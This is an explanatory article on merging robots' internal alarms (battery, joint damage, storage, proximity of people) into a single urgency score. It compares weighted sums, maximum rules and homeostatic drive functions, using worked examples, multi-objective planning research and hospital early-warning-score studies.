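# Merging an Agent's Internal Warning Signals into One Urgency Score

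## What are an agent's internal warning signals, and what does merging them mean?

Robots and other autonomous agents monitor their own condition. A delivery robot measures its battery charge, and a robot arm measures the current in its motors. When a reading moves toward a level at which the machine would fail or hurt someone, its software raises an internal warning signal, or *alarm*. The readings come in different units, such as volts, meters and gigabytes, so designers often rescale them to run from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the failure limit).

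Many designers then use a formula, called a *merging rule*, to combine the alarms into one number for how urgent the situation is, called an *urgency score*. Researchers also call such scores health, hazard, comfort or drive, and on some scales a high value is good. One number fits on a screen, and a program can easily check it against a threshold. But a robot with a nearly empty battery and a robot about to hit someone can get the same score, even though they need different actions. The score alone doesn't determine which alarm should govern the next action, a decision called *arbitration*. Some designers avoid merging by ranking the alarms in a strict order of priority or by giving each alarm its own limit.

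### Drives, from psychology to robots

The idea of an internal pressure to act is older than robotics. In the 1940s, the American psychologist Clark Hull explained much of behavior through drives. In his theory, a lack of food or water pushes an animal to act, and the animal repeats whatever reduces the lack. Later psychologists objected that animals also explore when they lack nothing, but the theory still appealed to engineers. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) bases a learning model of a mobile robot directly on it.

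*Robotic Comfort Zones*, an early proposal by Likhachev and Arkin, described a single "comfort level" that would reflect a robot's remaining energy, temperature and damage, as well as how familiar its surroundings were. The level set how strongly a home base attracted an exploring robot. In a test room, a real robot wandered as far as the tables at maximum comfort but never reached the nearer chairs at minimum comfort. These trials show that one number can steer a robot, but the researchers set that number by hand before each run and left open how energy, temperature and damage should combine into it.

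Later work addressed the missing step. The framework in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006) keeps the levels of different drives comparable and turns them into signals for learning. In *Socially Constrained Management Of Power Resources For Social Mobile Robots*, Deshmukh and Aylett (2012) gave each need of an office robot a desired value, or *set point*, and a weight for its importance. The robot could deliver a reminder by driving to someone's desk, which used 2 points of energy and added 4 points of social contact, or by speaking from where it stood, which used 0.5 points of energy and added 2 points of social contact. When its energy was low, it would probably speak without moving. The energy value fell on a preset schedule and was not yet linked to the real battery.

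### From a raw reading to a number between 0 and 1

Four kinds of alarm cover most of what such machines monitor: battery, damage, resources and safety.

The standard battery message in ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used collection of open-source robot software, gives charge as a fraction from 0 to 1. To turn this into an alarm, a designer has to invert it, so that it rises as the battery drains, and choose the charge that counts as failure. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026), a safety test for language models that control a humanoid robot, required the robot to sit down once its charge fell below 15%. With that limit, a natural alarm is (1 − charge) / (1 − 0.15), capped at 1, so a battery at 23.5% gives 0.9.

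A robot's joint has no sensor for damage, so designers infer it from another measurement. *Roboception and adaptation in a cognitive robot* (Augello, Gaglio and colleagues, 2023) uses the motor current of NAO, a small humanoid, because the current rises when something blocks a movement. Once the current passes a threshold that could harm the hardware over time, the warning signal rises as 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is how long the overload has lasted. The designer picks the constant τ, which determines how quickly an overload counts as serious. The signal reaches 0.63 after one τ and 0.9 after about 2.3 τ.

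Resource alarms cover whatever else the agent can run out of, such as memory or disk space. The disk monitor described in ROS's *The diagnostic_common_diagnostics package* reports OK above 5% free space, a warning between 5% and 1%, and an error below 1%. Its output has three discrete levels, unlike the battery and damage alarms, which vary continuously.

Safety alarms warn of harm to people outside the robot, but each alarm is still a number inside the robot's software. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) models the usual arrangement around a factory robot arm. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The arm runs at full speed while the person stays beyond an outer boundary, reduces its speed linearly as the person approaches, and stops at an inner boundary. Inverting this speed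 curve gives an alarm that rises from 0 at the outer boundary to 1 at the inner one. The inner boundary must be far enough away to cover the distance that the robot and person travel while the system reacts and the arm brakes, with the person walking at 1.6 meters per second. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of the ISO 10218 robot safety standard contains the formulas for this distance. In one factory cell, the distance was 1.744 meters.

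Even when physics fixes the limit, designers still choose the shape of the curve below it. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) replaced the straight ramp with an exponential one for more sensitivity close to the danger point. For the battery, Augello and colleagues divided the current drawn by the charge left, each as a share of its maximum, and used an arctangent to map the ratio to a value between 0 and 1. Under their formula, a battery at 23.5% gives 0.26 when the robot draws a tenth of its maximum current and 0.72 when it draws half. The straight-line formula gives 0.9 in both cases. Both formulas are defensible, since the straight-line one tracks how close the battery is to empty and the arctangent one tracks how fast it is getting there.

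### An inspection robot in three states

A simple example makes the problem concrete. A wheeled robot inspects an industrial plant and has four alarms, always listed in the same order.

| State | Battery | Joint damage | Storage | Person too close | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Drive to the charger |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Schedule routine maintenance |
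| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Stop at once |

Suppose the battery limit is 15% and the person alarm rises from 0 at 3.5 meters to 1 at 1.5 meters. In state A, the robot has 23.5% of its charge left and the nearest person is 3.3 meters away. In state C, the battery is 91.5% full, but someone is standing 1.7 meters away, 20 centimeters outside the limit. The two states have the same four alarm values in different places, but they need different responses. A robot that heads for the charger in state C may drive into the person, and one that stops in state A may run out of charge there.

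### Why adding assumes more than ranking

Whether it makes sense to add alarms depends on what their numbers stand for. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the classic distinctions in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order of the numbers has meaning. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes these distinctions in terms of permissible transformations, which are changes to the numbers that leave the measurement as legitimate as before. Any change that preserves order is permissible on an ordinal scale, while an interval scale allows only changes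 of unit or zero point.

Most raw readings are on ratio scales, but an alarm meant to express how serious a reading is may not be. Designers seldom have evidence that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 on the battery alarm matters as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, let alone as much as the same step on the person alarm. Some alarms are ordinal even though software stores them as numbers. In a hard-drive monitor for ROS, Watts coded OK, warning and error as 0, 1 and 2. Averaging those codes over two drives would treat one error and one healthy drive the same as two warnings, even though the codes only rank the states and don't establish that an error is twice as bad as a warning.

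The four alarms add up to 1.2 in both state A and state B. If we square each alarm before adding, A comes to 0.84 and B to 0.36, so A looks more urgent. If we take square roots instead, A comes to 1.90 and B to 2.19, so B looks more urgent. Neither change affects the order of values on any single alarm. So if the alarms are only ordinal, all three calculations are equally legitimate, and adding cannot settle which state is worse.

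Stevens granted that averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results, and he did not want to ban them. He attributed their error to the unequal steps on the scale. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to the classification itself and argued that its users ignore decades of progress in data analysis. For a robot, the more practical test is whether the score tracks something that matters.

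Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) ran such a test in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*. Borrowing from hospital triage, they turned readings such as jolts, wheel slip and laser noise into "vitals" between 0 and 1, added them up and converted the total into a health score. They then sent a robot across courses of varying difficulty. Average health tended to be lower on runs that took longer to finish, with a rank correlation of −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on a real robot. So a sum of roughly scaled alarms can be informative. But a rank correlation compares only orderings, so it does not show that equal steps in health mean equal amounts of trouble.

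Some merging rules do not even preserve order, so a worse condition can get a better score. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (Swinton, McGookin and Thomson, 2024) averages four vitals into a probability that the rover's performance has degraded, then defines health as 1 minus the entropy of that probability. Entropy measures uncertainty and peaks when the probability is one half. The health score dropped as intended in simulations of a gyroscope error and a dead motor. Taken literally, however, the formula gives a health of 1 when degradation is certainly absent, 0 when the odds are even, and 1 again when degradation is certain, so a rover clearly failing on all four vitals would be scored as perfectly healthy.

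### How an agent learns from rewards

Some agents learn how to respond to their alarms. An *agent* is anything that observes and acts, whether a robot or a program. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is one of the things it can do there, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. After each step the agent receives a number called a *reward*. *Reinforcement learning* methods use trial and error to find a policy that accumulates as much reward as possible. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) describes the standard form, in which the agent maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount γ is usually below 1, so later rewards count for less.

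For example, Augello and colleagues sorted the NAO robot's battery signal into four states (Normal, Hungry, Starved and Out of Charge) and let it choose between working at full pace, working in an economy mode and recharging. In the Hungry state, economy mode earned an immediate reward of 75, while recharging carried a penalty of 35. But after training with γ at 0.7, the agent's long-run value was about 82 for recharging and about 6 for economy mode, because recharging led back to the Normal state, where full-pace work earned 124. The researchers then changed the rewards to represent an urgent task, without changing anything about the battery, and the agent now valued full-pace work most highly in the Hungry state.

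### Four uses of one score

An urgency score can be shown to people, trigger an emergency routine, or be used as a policy input or a reward. A flaw that makes it useless for one of these purposes may hardly matter for another.

In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) tested the score as a display. Eight people supervised a simulated robot, once with a colored health bar on the screen and once without. With the bar, they steered by hand for 65% of the time the robot was in poor health, compared with 45% without it. The bar also took some of their attention, and their accuracy on a side task fell from 95% to 90%. One participant did not know what to do when the bar turned amber. The sample is small, but the amber problem is easy to understand, because a color shows that something is wrong without showing what. A person can at least look at the camera image or the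 separate gauges to find out.

A trigger starts a fixed routine when a signal crosses a threshold. The underwater inspection robot in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) returns to the surface if its battery runs low or a fault occurs. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou suggested a similar trigger based on merged health, which fell below −1.4 when their real robot got stuck, but they did not build it. The score only has to be on the correct side of the threshold here, so unequal steps in the final score don't matter. But a single threshold can start only one routine, and the inspection robot needs different routines in states A and C.

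When the score is an input to the policy, the loss of detail can be much more serious. If the score is the only input and states A and C have equal scores, the agent cannot tell them apart, so training cannot teach it to recharge in one and stop in the other. Giving the policy the four alarms alongside the score removes this problem.

When the score is used as a reward, it shapes what the agent learns to do. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a *drive function* measures how far all the internal variables are from their set points, and the agent receives a reward for reducing that distance. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines this reward as β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁), where Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ are the drive at successive time steps and β is a scaling constant. With β at 1, a fall in drive from 1.2 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.8. The size of each change in drive matters because the agent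 will accept a worse reading on one alarm whenever the merging rule gives enough reward for a better reading on another.

However, a merged reward does not require a merged input. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* observe their internal condition directly, even though their reward comes from a single drive. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) likewise treats estimates of internal state as both a reward signal and a means of adjusting behavior. An inspection robot built this way could tell state A from state C and learn a different response to each, but the merging rule would still determine how much danger to a person it would accept for a fuller battery.

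## How do the usual merging formulas trade one alarm against another?

Every merging rule sets an exchange rate between alarms, which is how far one alarm must fall to offset a rise in another. Designers seldom choose this rate directly, because it follows from the formula they pick. The three usual formulas are the weighted sum, the maximum and the drive function, and whether state A or state B of the inspection robot scores as more urgent depends on which one is used.

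### The weighted sum

A *weighted sum* multiplies each alarm by a fixed weight and adds the results. For four alarms a₁ to a₄ with weights w₁ to w₄, the urgency score is

U = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, call the weighted sum the most prominent approach to robot planning with several objectives, and list uses in self-driving cars, robot arms and teams of robots. Some designers let the weights vary. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, describe an earlier learning model by Konidaris and Barto whose weights changed over time to give more importance to hard-to-reach resources. Laurencon and colleagues left changing weights out of their own model to keep it easier to analyze.

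With every weight set to 1, states A and B both score 1.2. State A has one serious alarm and state B has four mild ones, but the three low readings in A offset the high one, an effect called *compensation*. A plain sum allows this even when a signal reaches its failure limit. A robot with an empty battery and no other problem scores 1.0, which is lower than the score of the robot in state B, which only needs routine maintenance.

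Raising a weight changes how far one alarm must fall to offset a rise in another, but it doesn't prevent the offsetting. Suppose the designer gives the person alarm a weight of 10. State C now scores 9.3, state B 3.9 and state A 2.1, which looks much more sensible. But a fall of 0.5 in the battery alarm still offsets a rise of 0.05 in the person alarm, which on this robot's scale means the person is 10 centimeters closer. The same fall offsets those 10 centimeters whether the person is 3 meters away, where they hardly matter, or 1.6 meters away, where they bring the person to the limit.

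Compensation is sometimes acceptable. An owner may be happy to accept a fuller disk in return for a fuller battery, at least while neither is close to failure. But a weighted sum trades every pair of alarms at a fixed rate, whatever their levels, including pairs that nobody would want to trade.

### The maximum

The simplest way to prevent compensation is to let the highest alarm set the score:

U = max(w₁a₁, w₂a₂, w₃a₃, w₄a₄)

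With every weight set to 1, state A scores 0.9 and state B scores 0.3. No number of good readings can lower state A's score below 0.9.

The drawback of taking the maximum is that only the highest alarm affects the score. A robot with all four alarms at 0.9 gets the same 0.9 as state A. A robot with one alarm at 0.35 and the others at 0 ranks above state B, even though four mild problems at once may be a sign that the whole machine is wearing out. Clearing the disk in state A leaves the score at 0.9, so a planner that tries only to lower the score gains nothing by clearing it.

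Wilde and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a very small multiple of the plain sum as a tie-breaker. If the multiple is 0.01, state A scores 0.912 and the robot with four alarms at 0.9 scores 0.936, so they no longer tie. Because the correction is deliberately too small to do more than break ties, state B, at 0.312, still ranks below the robot with a single alarm at 0.35.

One advantage of the maximum over the sum is that it depends less on how the alarms are scaled. Under the sum, squaring every alarm put state A ahead of state B, and taking square roots put B ahead. Under the maximum, A stays ahead either way, with 0.81 against 0.09 after squaring and 0.95 against 0.55 after taking roots. The highest alarm stays highest whenever the designer applies the same order-preserving change to every alarm. The maximum still requires a battery reading of 0.5 to be about as serious as a joint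 reading of 0.5.

### The drive function

The drive function lets the designer choose a position between the sum and the maximum. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, introduced it as a model of how an animal's bodily needs combine into one motivation to act:

D = (sum of |set point − value|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The vertical bars mean the absolute size of the difference, so a body that is too hot and a body that is too cold both have a positive drive. The formula raises each difference to the power n, adds the results, and takes the m-th root of the total. The inspection robot's alarms are already deviations from a desired value of 0, so the formula can use them directly as the differences.

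*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used n = 4 and m = 2 for simulated agents that had to keep four internal variables at their set points. With these values, the battery alarm in state A contributes 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and the other three alarms together add only 0.0003. The square root of the total is about 0.81. In state B, each alarm contributes 0.0081, for a total of 0.0324 and a square root of 0.18.

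| Merging rule | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (n = 1, m = 1) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Drive function, n = 2, m = 2 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Drive function, n = 4, m = 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Drive function, n = 4, m = 4 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.30 |

State C, which has the same values as state A in a different order, gets the same score as A in every row.

Setting n = m = 2 gives the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the set point, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. In their article, Keramati and Gutkin describe n = m = 1 this way, but that setting gives the plain sum. If n and m stay equal as they grow, the result approaches the maximum.

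The exponent n controls how much more a large alarm counts than a small one. Matching a single alarm at 0.9 takes (0.9/0.3)ⁿ, or 3ⁿ, alarms at 0.3. That is 3 alarms when n is 1, 9 when n is 2, and 81 when n is 4. Mild alarms can still compensate for a serious one when n is 4, but few robots have 81 alarms, so the serious alarm will nearly always outrank them.

The root m can't change which of two states scores higher, because taking a root preserves order. But it changes the size of the differences between scores, which matters when the score serves as a reward.

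When the root m is above 1, one large alarm reduces how much the score falls when any other alarm is lowered. If the robot in state B lowers its battery alarm from 0.3 to 0.2, with n = 4 and m = 2, the score falls by 0.019. If the person alarm is instead at 0.9 and the other three are at 0.3, the same change in the battery alarm lowers the score by only 0.004. With m = 1, the score would fall by 0.0065 in both cases.

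Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because animals show it. Hunger suppresses sexual behavior, for instance, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. They showed that choosing n > m > 1 also reproduces three other patterns: a larger helping is worth more than a small one, food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and the animal avoids risk. A single alarm with n = 4 and m = 2 illustrates the risk avoidance, because its score is the square of the alarm. An alarm that stays at 0.5 has an average score of 0.25, while one that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 has the same average reading but an average score of 0.41. A plain sum would rate the two equally.

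That is a good property for a robot too, since an alarm at 0.9 leaves little margin if something unexpected happens. The suppression of other needs is harder to judge. It makes sense for the robot to give its battery less weight while someone is standing right next to it. But if a broken scanner holds the person alarm at 0.9, nothing the robot does will lower it, and charging will be undervalued for as long as the fault lasts. The animal evidence can't settle whether a robot should work like this, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to match animal behavior, without considering machine failures.

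### How scaling decides the result

All of these formulas take the alarm values as given, but in practice the scale chosen for those values can matter as much as the formula.

Suppose a robot's battery is at 60% and would last 30 minutes from full under a normal load. The robot is climbing a ramp and drawing about one and a half times its normal current, so it has 12 minutes left instead of 18. The battery alarm is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the designer scales it by charge, and 1 − 12/30 = 0.6 if the designer scales it by time. A worn joint has put the damage alarm at 0.5. A robot that acts on its highest alarm will therefore go for repair under the first scale and drive to the charger under the second, even though its condition is the same in both cases. Treating 15% charge as the failure limit, as in the earlier formula, raises the charge-based alarm only to 0.47, which is still below the damage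 alarm.

Minutes are the better measure if the robot must reach a distant charger at its current load. Charge is better if the robot is about to reach the top of the ramp, because the 12-minute estimate is based on the climb continuing. A fixed weight can't reconcile the two scales. Multiplying the charge-based alarm by 1.5 makes them agree on the ramp, but under a normal load both scales read 0.4, and the weighted alarm would read 0.6.

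The drive function magnifies this kind of disagreement. With n = 4, an alarm of 0.6 contributes 0.1296 to the total and an alarm of 0.4 contributes 0.0256, so a factor of 1.5 in the scale becomes a factor of about 5 in the contribution. But a high n makes the scaling of small alarms almost irrelevant, so a designer who chooses a high n, or the maximum, should be most careful about how the alarms compare near their upper ends.

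Changing an alarm's range has a less obvious effect. The inspection robot's person alarm rises from 0 at 3.5 meters to 1 at 1.5 meters. If the designer wants earlier warnings and moves the starting point to 5.5 meters, the alarm becomes higher at every distance between 1.5 and 5.5 meters, which seems to make the robot more cautious.

| State | Distance to person | Old person alarm | New person alarm | Old sum | New sum |
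|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 m | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| B | 2.9 m | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| C | 1.7 m | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

State C, where someone is standing 20 centimeters outside the limit, has gone from a three-way tie to last place. Stretching the range halved what each 20 centimeters toward the robot adds to the alarm, from 0.1 to 0.05. To keep the old exchange rate, the designer would have had to double the weight as well. A weight therefore measures the importance of moving from one end of an alarm's range to the other, rather than the importance of the alarm itself, and it needs revising whenever the range changes. A common unit, such as the probability of failure in the next hour, would remove much of this arbitrariness if designers could estimate it.

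### One fault, two alarms

A sum also counts a problem twice when two alarms respond to it. Suppose a robot has one alarm for motor current and another for motor temperature. If a motor gets stuck and both alarms rise to 0.6, their sum is 1.2, which is more than the 0.9 that comes from a person standing 1.7 meters away. The maximum gives 0.6 for the motor and 0.9 for the person. The drive function with n = 4 and m = 2 gives 0.51 for the motor and 0.81 for the person. It still counts the motor twice, but the extra amount is too small to change the order.

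Designers can build this overlap into a robot without noticing. In the humanoid that Augello and colleagues studied, the damage signal and the battery signal both depend on electric current, so if the two were added together, a single blocked arm could raise the sum by nearly 1. If the battery is at 60% and the blocked arm raises the current from a tenth of its maximum to half, the battery signal rises from 0.11 to 0.44. Once the overload has lasted for one time constant, the damage signal has also risen from 0 to 0.63.

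Halving the weights of both motor alarms would fix the stuck-motor case. But on a hot day the temperature alarm might rise alone, and would then count for only half of what it should. A better fix is to group the alarms that measure the same harm, take the highest in each group, and then merge the groups. In the example, the motor group would contribute 0.6 whether one or both of its alarms rose.

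Grouping alarms is right only if they measure the same harm. A blocked arm that overheats its motor and drains the battery has created two problems, and the robot may need to deal with both. Two alarms that rise together can also be evidence that a fault is real, because two sensors are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment. The robot then has more reason to trust the reading, but the fault is no more serious.

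### Compromises that no weighting can select

Weighted sums have another limit that careful scaling and tuning can't remove. Suppose the inspection robot must cross the plant by one of three routes. The planner gives each route two scores from 0 to 1, one for the charge it saves and one for the distance it keeps from people. This time, higher scores are better.

| Route | Charge saved | Distance from people |
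|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through a busy hall | 1 | 0 |
| Middle aisle | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Long detour | 0 | 1 |

The middle aisle is a real compromise. It is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other route does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. If the charge score has a weight of w and the distance score has a weight of 1 − w, the shortcut's total is w, the detour's is 1 − w, and the aisle's is 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w), which is always 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the aisle loses under every weighting.

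On a graph with one score on each axis, points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The best option is the last one this line touches as it slides outward. The aisle lies inside the straight line that joins the shortcut and the detour, so the sliding line always touches one of those two last, and no value of w selects the aisle. If the aisle scored 0.6 on both counts, it would lie outside the joining line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

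Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, brought this problem to the attention of researchers who train agents on several objectives at once. *Scalarisation* means turning several objectives into one number, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto-optimal options. They argued that scalarisation is fundamentally limited as a way to find the front, and supplied three test problems with known fronts so that others could measure what an algorithm misses.

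The maximum does select the aisle. Subtracting each score from 1 turns it into an alarm, so the shortcut has alarms of 0 and 1, the detour 1 and 0, and the aisle 0.6 and 0.6, which gives the aisle the lowest maximum. The drive function also selects the aisle for any n above about 1.36, since 2 × 0.6ⁿ is then less than 1. Wilde and colleagues explain that for any Pareto-optimal option, some set of weights makes the maximum select it. In their example, a robot must pass two obstacles by the shortest path while keeping its distance, and no tuning of the sum produced the intermediate paths.

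Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* that, with the same weights, the largest weighted objective under the sum's choice is at most n times as large as it needs to be, where n is the number of objectives. For example, if four equally weighted alarms are 1, 0, 0 and 0 under one option and 0.26 each under another, minimizing the sum selects the option with the failed component, because 1 is less than 1.04. Its worst alarm is 3.8 times as high as it had to be, close to the bound of 4.

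Designers have good reasons to keep using the sum. On a map made of discrete points, the sum allows fast exact planning. The maximum of four alarms is trivial to compute, but planning a route that minimizes it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The approximate method of Kalavadia and colleagues is 10 to 100 times faster than earlier planners of this kind. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, also object that with the maximum, it is hard to tell in advance which weights will lead to which compromise, so the designer still has to search for the weights that lead to the middle aisle, even though they exist.

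Learning agents have the same difficulty. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained agents to steer a submarine toward treasure, with the more valuable treasures farther away. The task has 10 optimal trade-offs between value and time, and they tested each merging rule with 11 weightings. The weighted sum ended up with 2 of the 10, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. A version of the maximum that measures each objective's distance from its best value ended up with 3. In a second task, with three objectives and an unknown set of optimal trade-offs, the sum found more solutions than the maximum. So even when suitable weights are guaranteed to exist, a learning algorithm may not find the corresponding behavior.

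The limit also disappears if the robot may choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin between the shortcut and the detour averages 0.5 on both scores, which beats the aisle's 0.4. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the general point that mixtures of the policies found by weighted sums are enough to cover the alternatives. But an average is a poor guide when each run matters individually. On half its trips, the coin-tossing robot goes through the busy hall with the worst possible score for distance from people, and an injury can't average out over many trips the way battery wear can. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, give the example of a medical treatment, where patients care about their own outcome rather than the average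 over all patients. They restrict their study to policies that don't randomize, because some applications may accept nothing else.

How often the compromises that a weighted sum misses matter in practice depends on how strongly the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) is a method for automatically improving the software around an AI agent. It replaces the weighted sum with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which is another form of the maximum. On one benchmark, a single candidate ended up best on both objectives, so there was no compromise for a weighted sum to miss. The rule was still useful during the search because it rejected candidates that improved one objective while worsening the other.

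### A test from hospitals

There is little direct evidence on which merging rule works best for robots, but hospitals have tested a similar question on a very large scale. Nurses in many British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians of London published in 2012. It converts seven observations into points: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness. Each gets 0 to 3 points, except extra oxygen, which gets at most 2. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* gives the scale for the revised version, NEWS2, in which 12 to 20 breaths a minute earn 0 points, 21 to 24 earn 2, and 25 or more earn 3.

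The College recommended calling a doctor when the total reached 5 or when any single sign scored 3 points. This rule combines a sum with a maximum. The total identifies patients with several moderate problems, and the single-sign trigger is meant to identify those with one extreme problem and otherwise normal signs.

*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the single-sign trigger was worth having. The researchers used 942,887 complete sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, and checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or needed unplanned intensive care within 24 hours. Sicker patients have more observations taken, so to compare risks the researchers drew one set at random from each stay and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

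The total was more informative. The odds of a serious outcome were about a quarter as high (odds ratio 0.26) for patients with a total of 3 from a single sign as for patients with a total of 5, and about half as high (0.53) for those with a total of 4 that included a 3. The guidance called for a doctor in all three cases. Jarvis and colleagues then calculated how each rule would have affected the hospital's staff.

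| Rule for calling a doctor | Calls per day | Serious outcomes detected per day |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 (93.6%) |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single sign at 3 | 307 | 3.08 (96.3%) |

The single-sign trigger increased the number of calls by 40% and the number of detected outcomes by 3%. Each extra detection therefore required roughly 1,000 extra calls, compared with about 74 calls per detection when only the total triggered calls.

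Some of this result comes from how the score was built. NEWS is derived from an earlier score whose designers chose the points so that the total would predict death within 24 hours, while a committee chose the single-sign trigger by consensus. The study also covers only one hospital, where staff may have acted sooner for patients with one obviously extreme sign, which would have made those patients look safer than they were.

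A follow-up, *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (2015), suggests that the total doesn't need finely graded points. Jarvis and colleagues simplified 36 published scoring systems to give 1 point for any abnormal reading and 0 for a normal one, then tested them on more than 1.5 million sets of observations. Only the standard NEWS did better than its simplified version, which could also mean considerably more work for staff.

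*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system* reaches the opposite conclusion about single signs. It reports that a system based on them outperformed NEWS, and attributes this partly to a lower activation threshold and a broader clinical scope. Those differences make it hard to isolate the effect of the merging rule. The same article cites a 2021 Cochrane review, which concluded that early warning and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths and unplanned intensive care, so a score that predicts trouble well may still not improve outcomes.

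The result in favor of the total should apply best to robots whose alarms are symptoms of one underlying problem. A failing gearbox may slightly raise motor current, temperature and vibration before any of them becomes extreme, much as a serious infection affects pulse, breathing and temperature together. If the response is to call a technician, a total is a sensible trigger, and the maximum would miss the pattern. The designer would still need records of actual failures to choose the points, and few robot builders have close to a million observations.

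It carries over poorly to the inspection robot. A low battery and an approaching person have no common cause, so their sum doesn't measure the progress of any single illness. A high NEWS also prompts a doctor to examine the patient and work out what is wrong. The robot has no one to do this when it has to choose between driving to the charger and stopping, and in state C it has a fraction of a second to choose.

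Jarvis and colleagues concluded that most of the scales reached 3 points too early, and that there may be a case for single-sign triggers at more extreme values. Temperature was the exception, because patients at or below 35.0°C had a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than patients with a total of 5. A robot designer who adds single-alarm triggers to a total therefore has to set each one separately, at the reading where that alarm alone justifies a response.

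## Is there a common unit for battery, damage and safety?

Before merging the alarms, a designer can translate each one into its effect on a single final outcome, such as the probability of losing the robot. A low battery and a worn joint can then be compared by how much each raises that probability, so the merging formula doesn't have to set the exchange rate between them. This is the strongest case for using one number, and it comes from the study of animals.

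### Food and danger in one currency

An animal that leaves its shelter to feed gains energy but may meet a predator. The philosopher Spurrett quotes a 1986 passage in which the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued that any evolutionary explanation of behavior needs a "common currency" for comparing the costs and benefits of different actions. Their currency was expected future reproduction. *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics* gives a slightly simplified version, in which fitness is the resources an animal can put into reproduction multiplied by its probability of surviving until then. Suppose a feeding trip adds 10% to those resources but lowers the probability of survival from 0.90 to 0.80. Fitness falls by about 2%, so the animal should stay in its shelter. If the probability fell only to 0.85, fitness would rise by about 4%, so the animal should make the trip.

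Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, used an even simpler common unit, the death rate. At each time step, their simulated animal either rests in a safe refuge or forages, with a 40% chance of finding food and a small chance of being attacked. Attacks kill heavy animals more often because extra fat slows them down. The animal also dies if its energy reserves reach zero. They computed that total deaths are lowest when the animal forages at reserves of 19 units or below and rests otherwise.

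The threshold of 19 is the point where keeping a slightly larger reserve would cause as many extra deaths from predators as it would prevent from starvation, so nobody had to weigh hunger against fear to choose it. The threshold falls when predators are more common, because the animal then does better to accept a higher risk of starving. A robot's recharging threshold should likewise depend on how dangerous the trip to the charger is, rather than being fixed at 15% charge.

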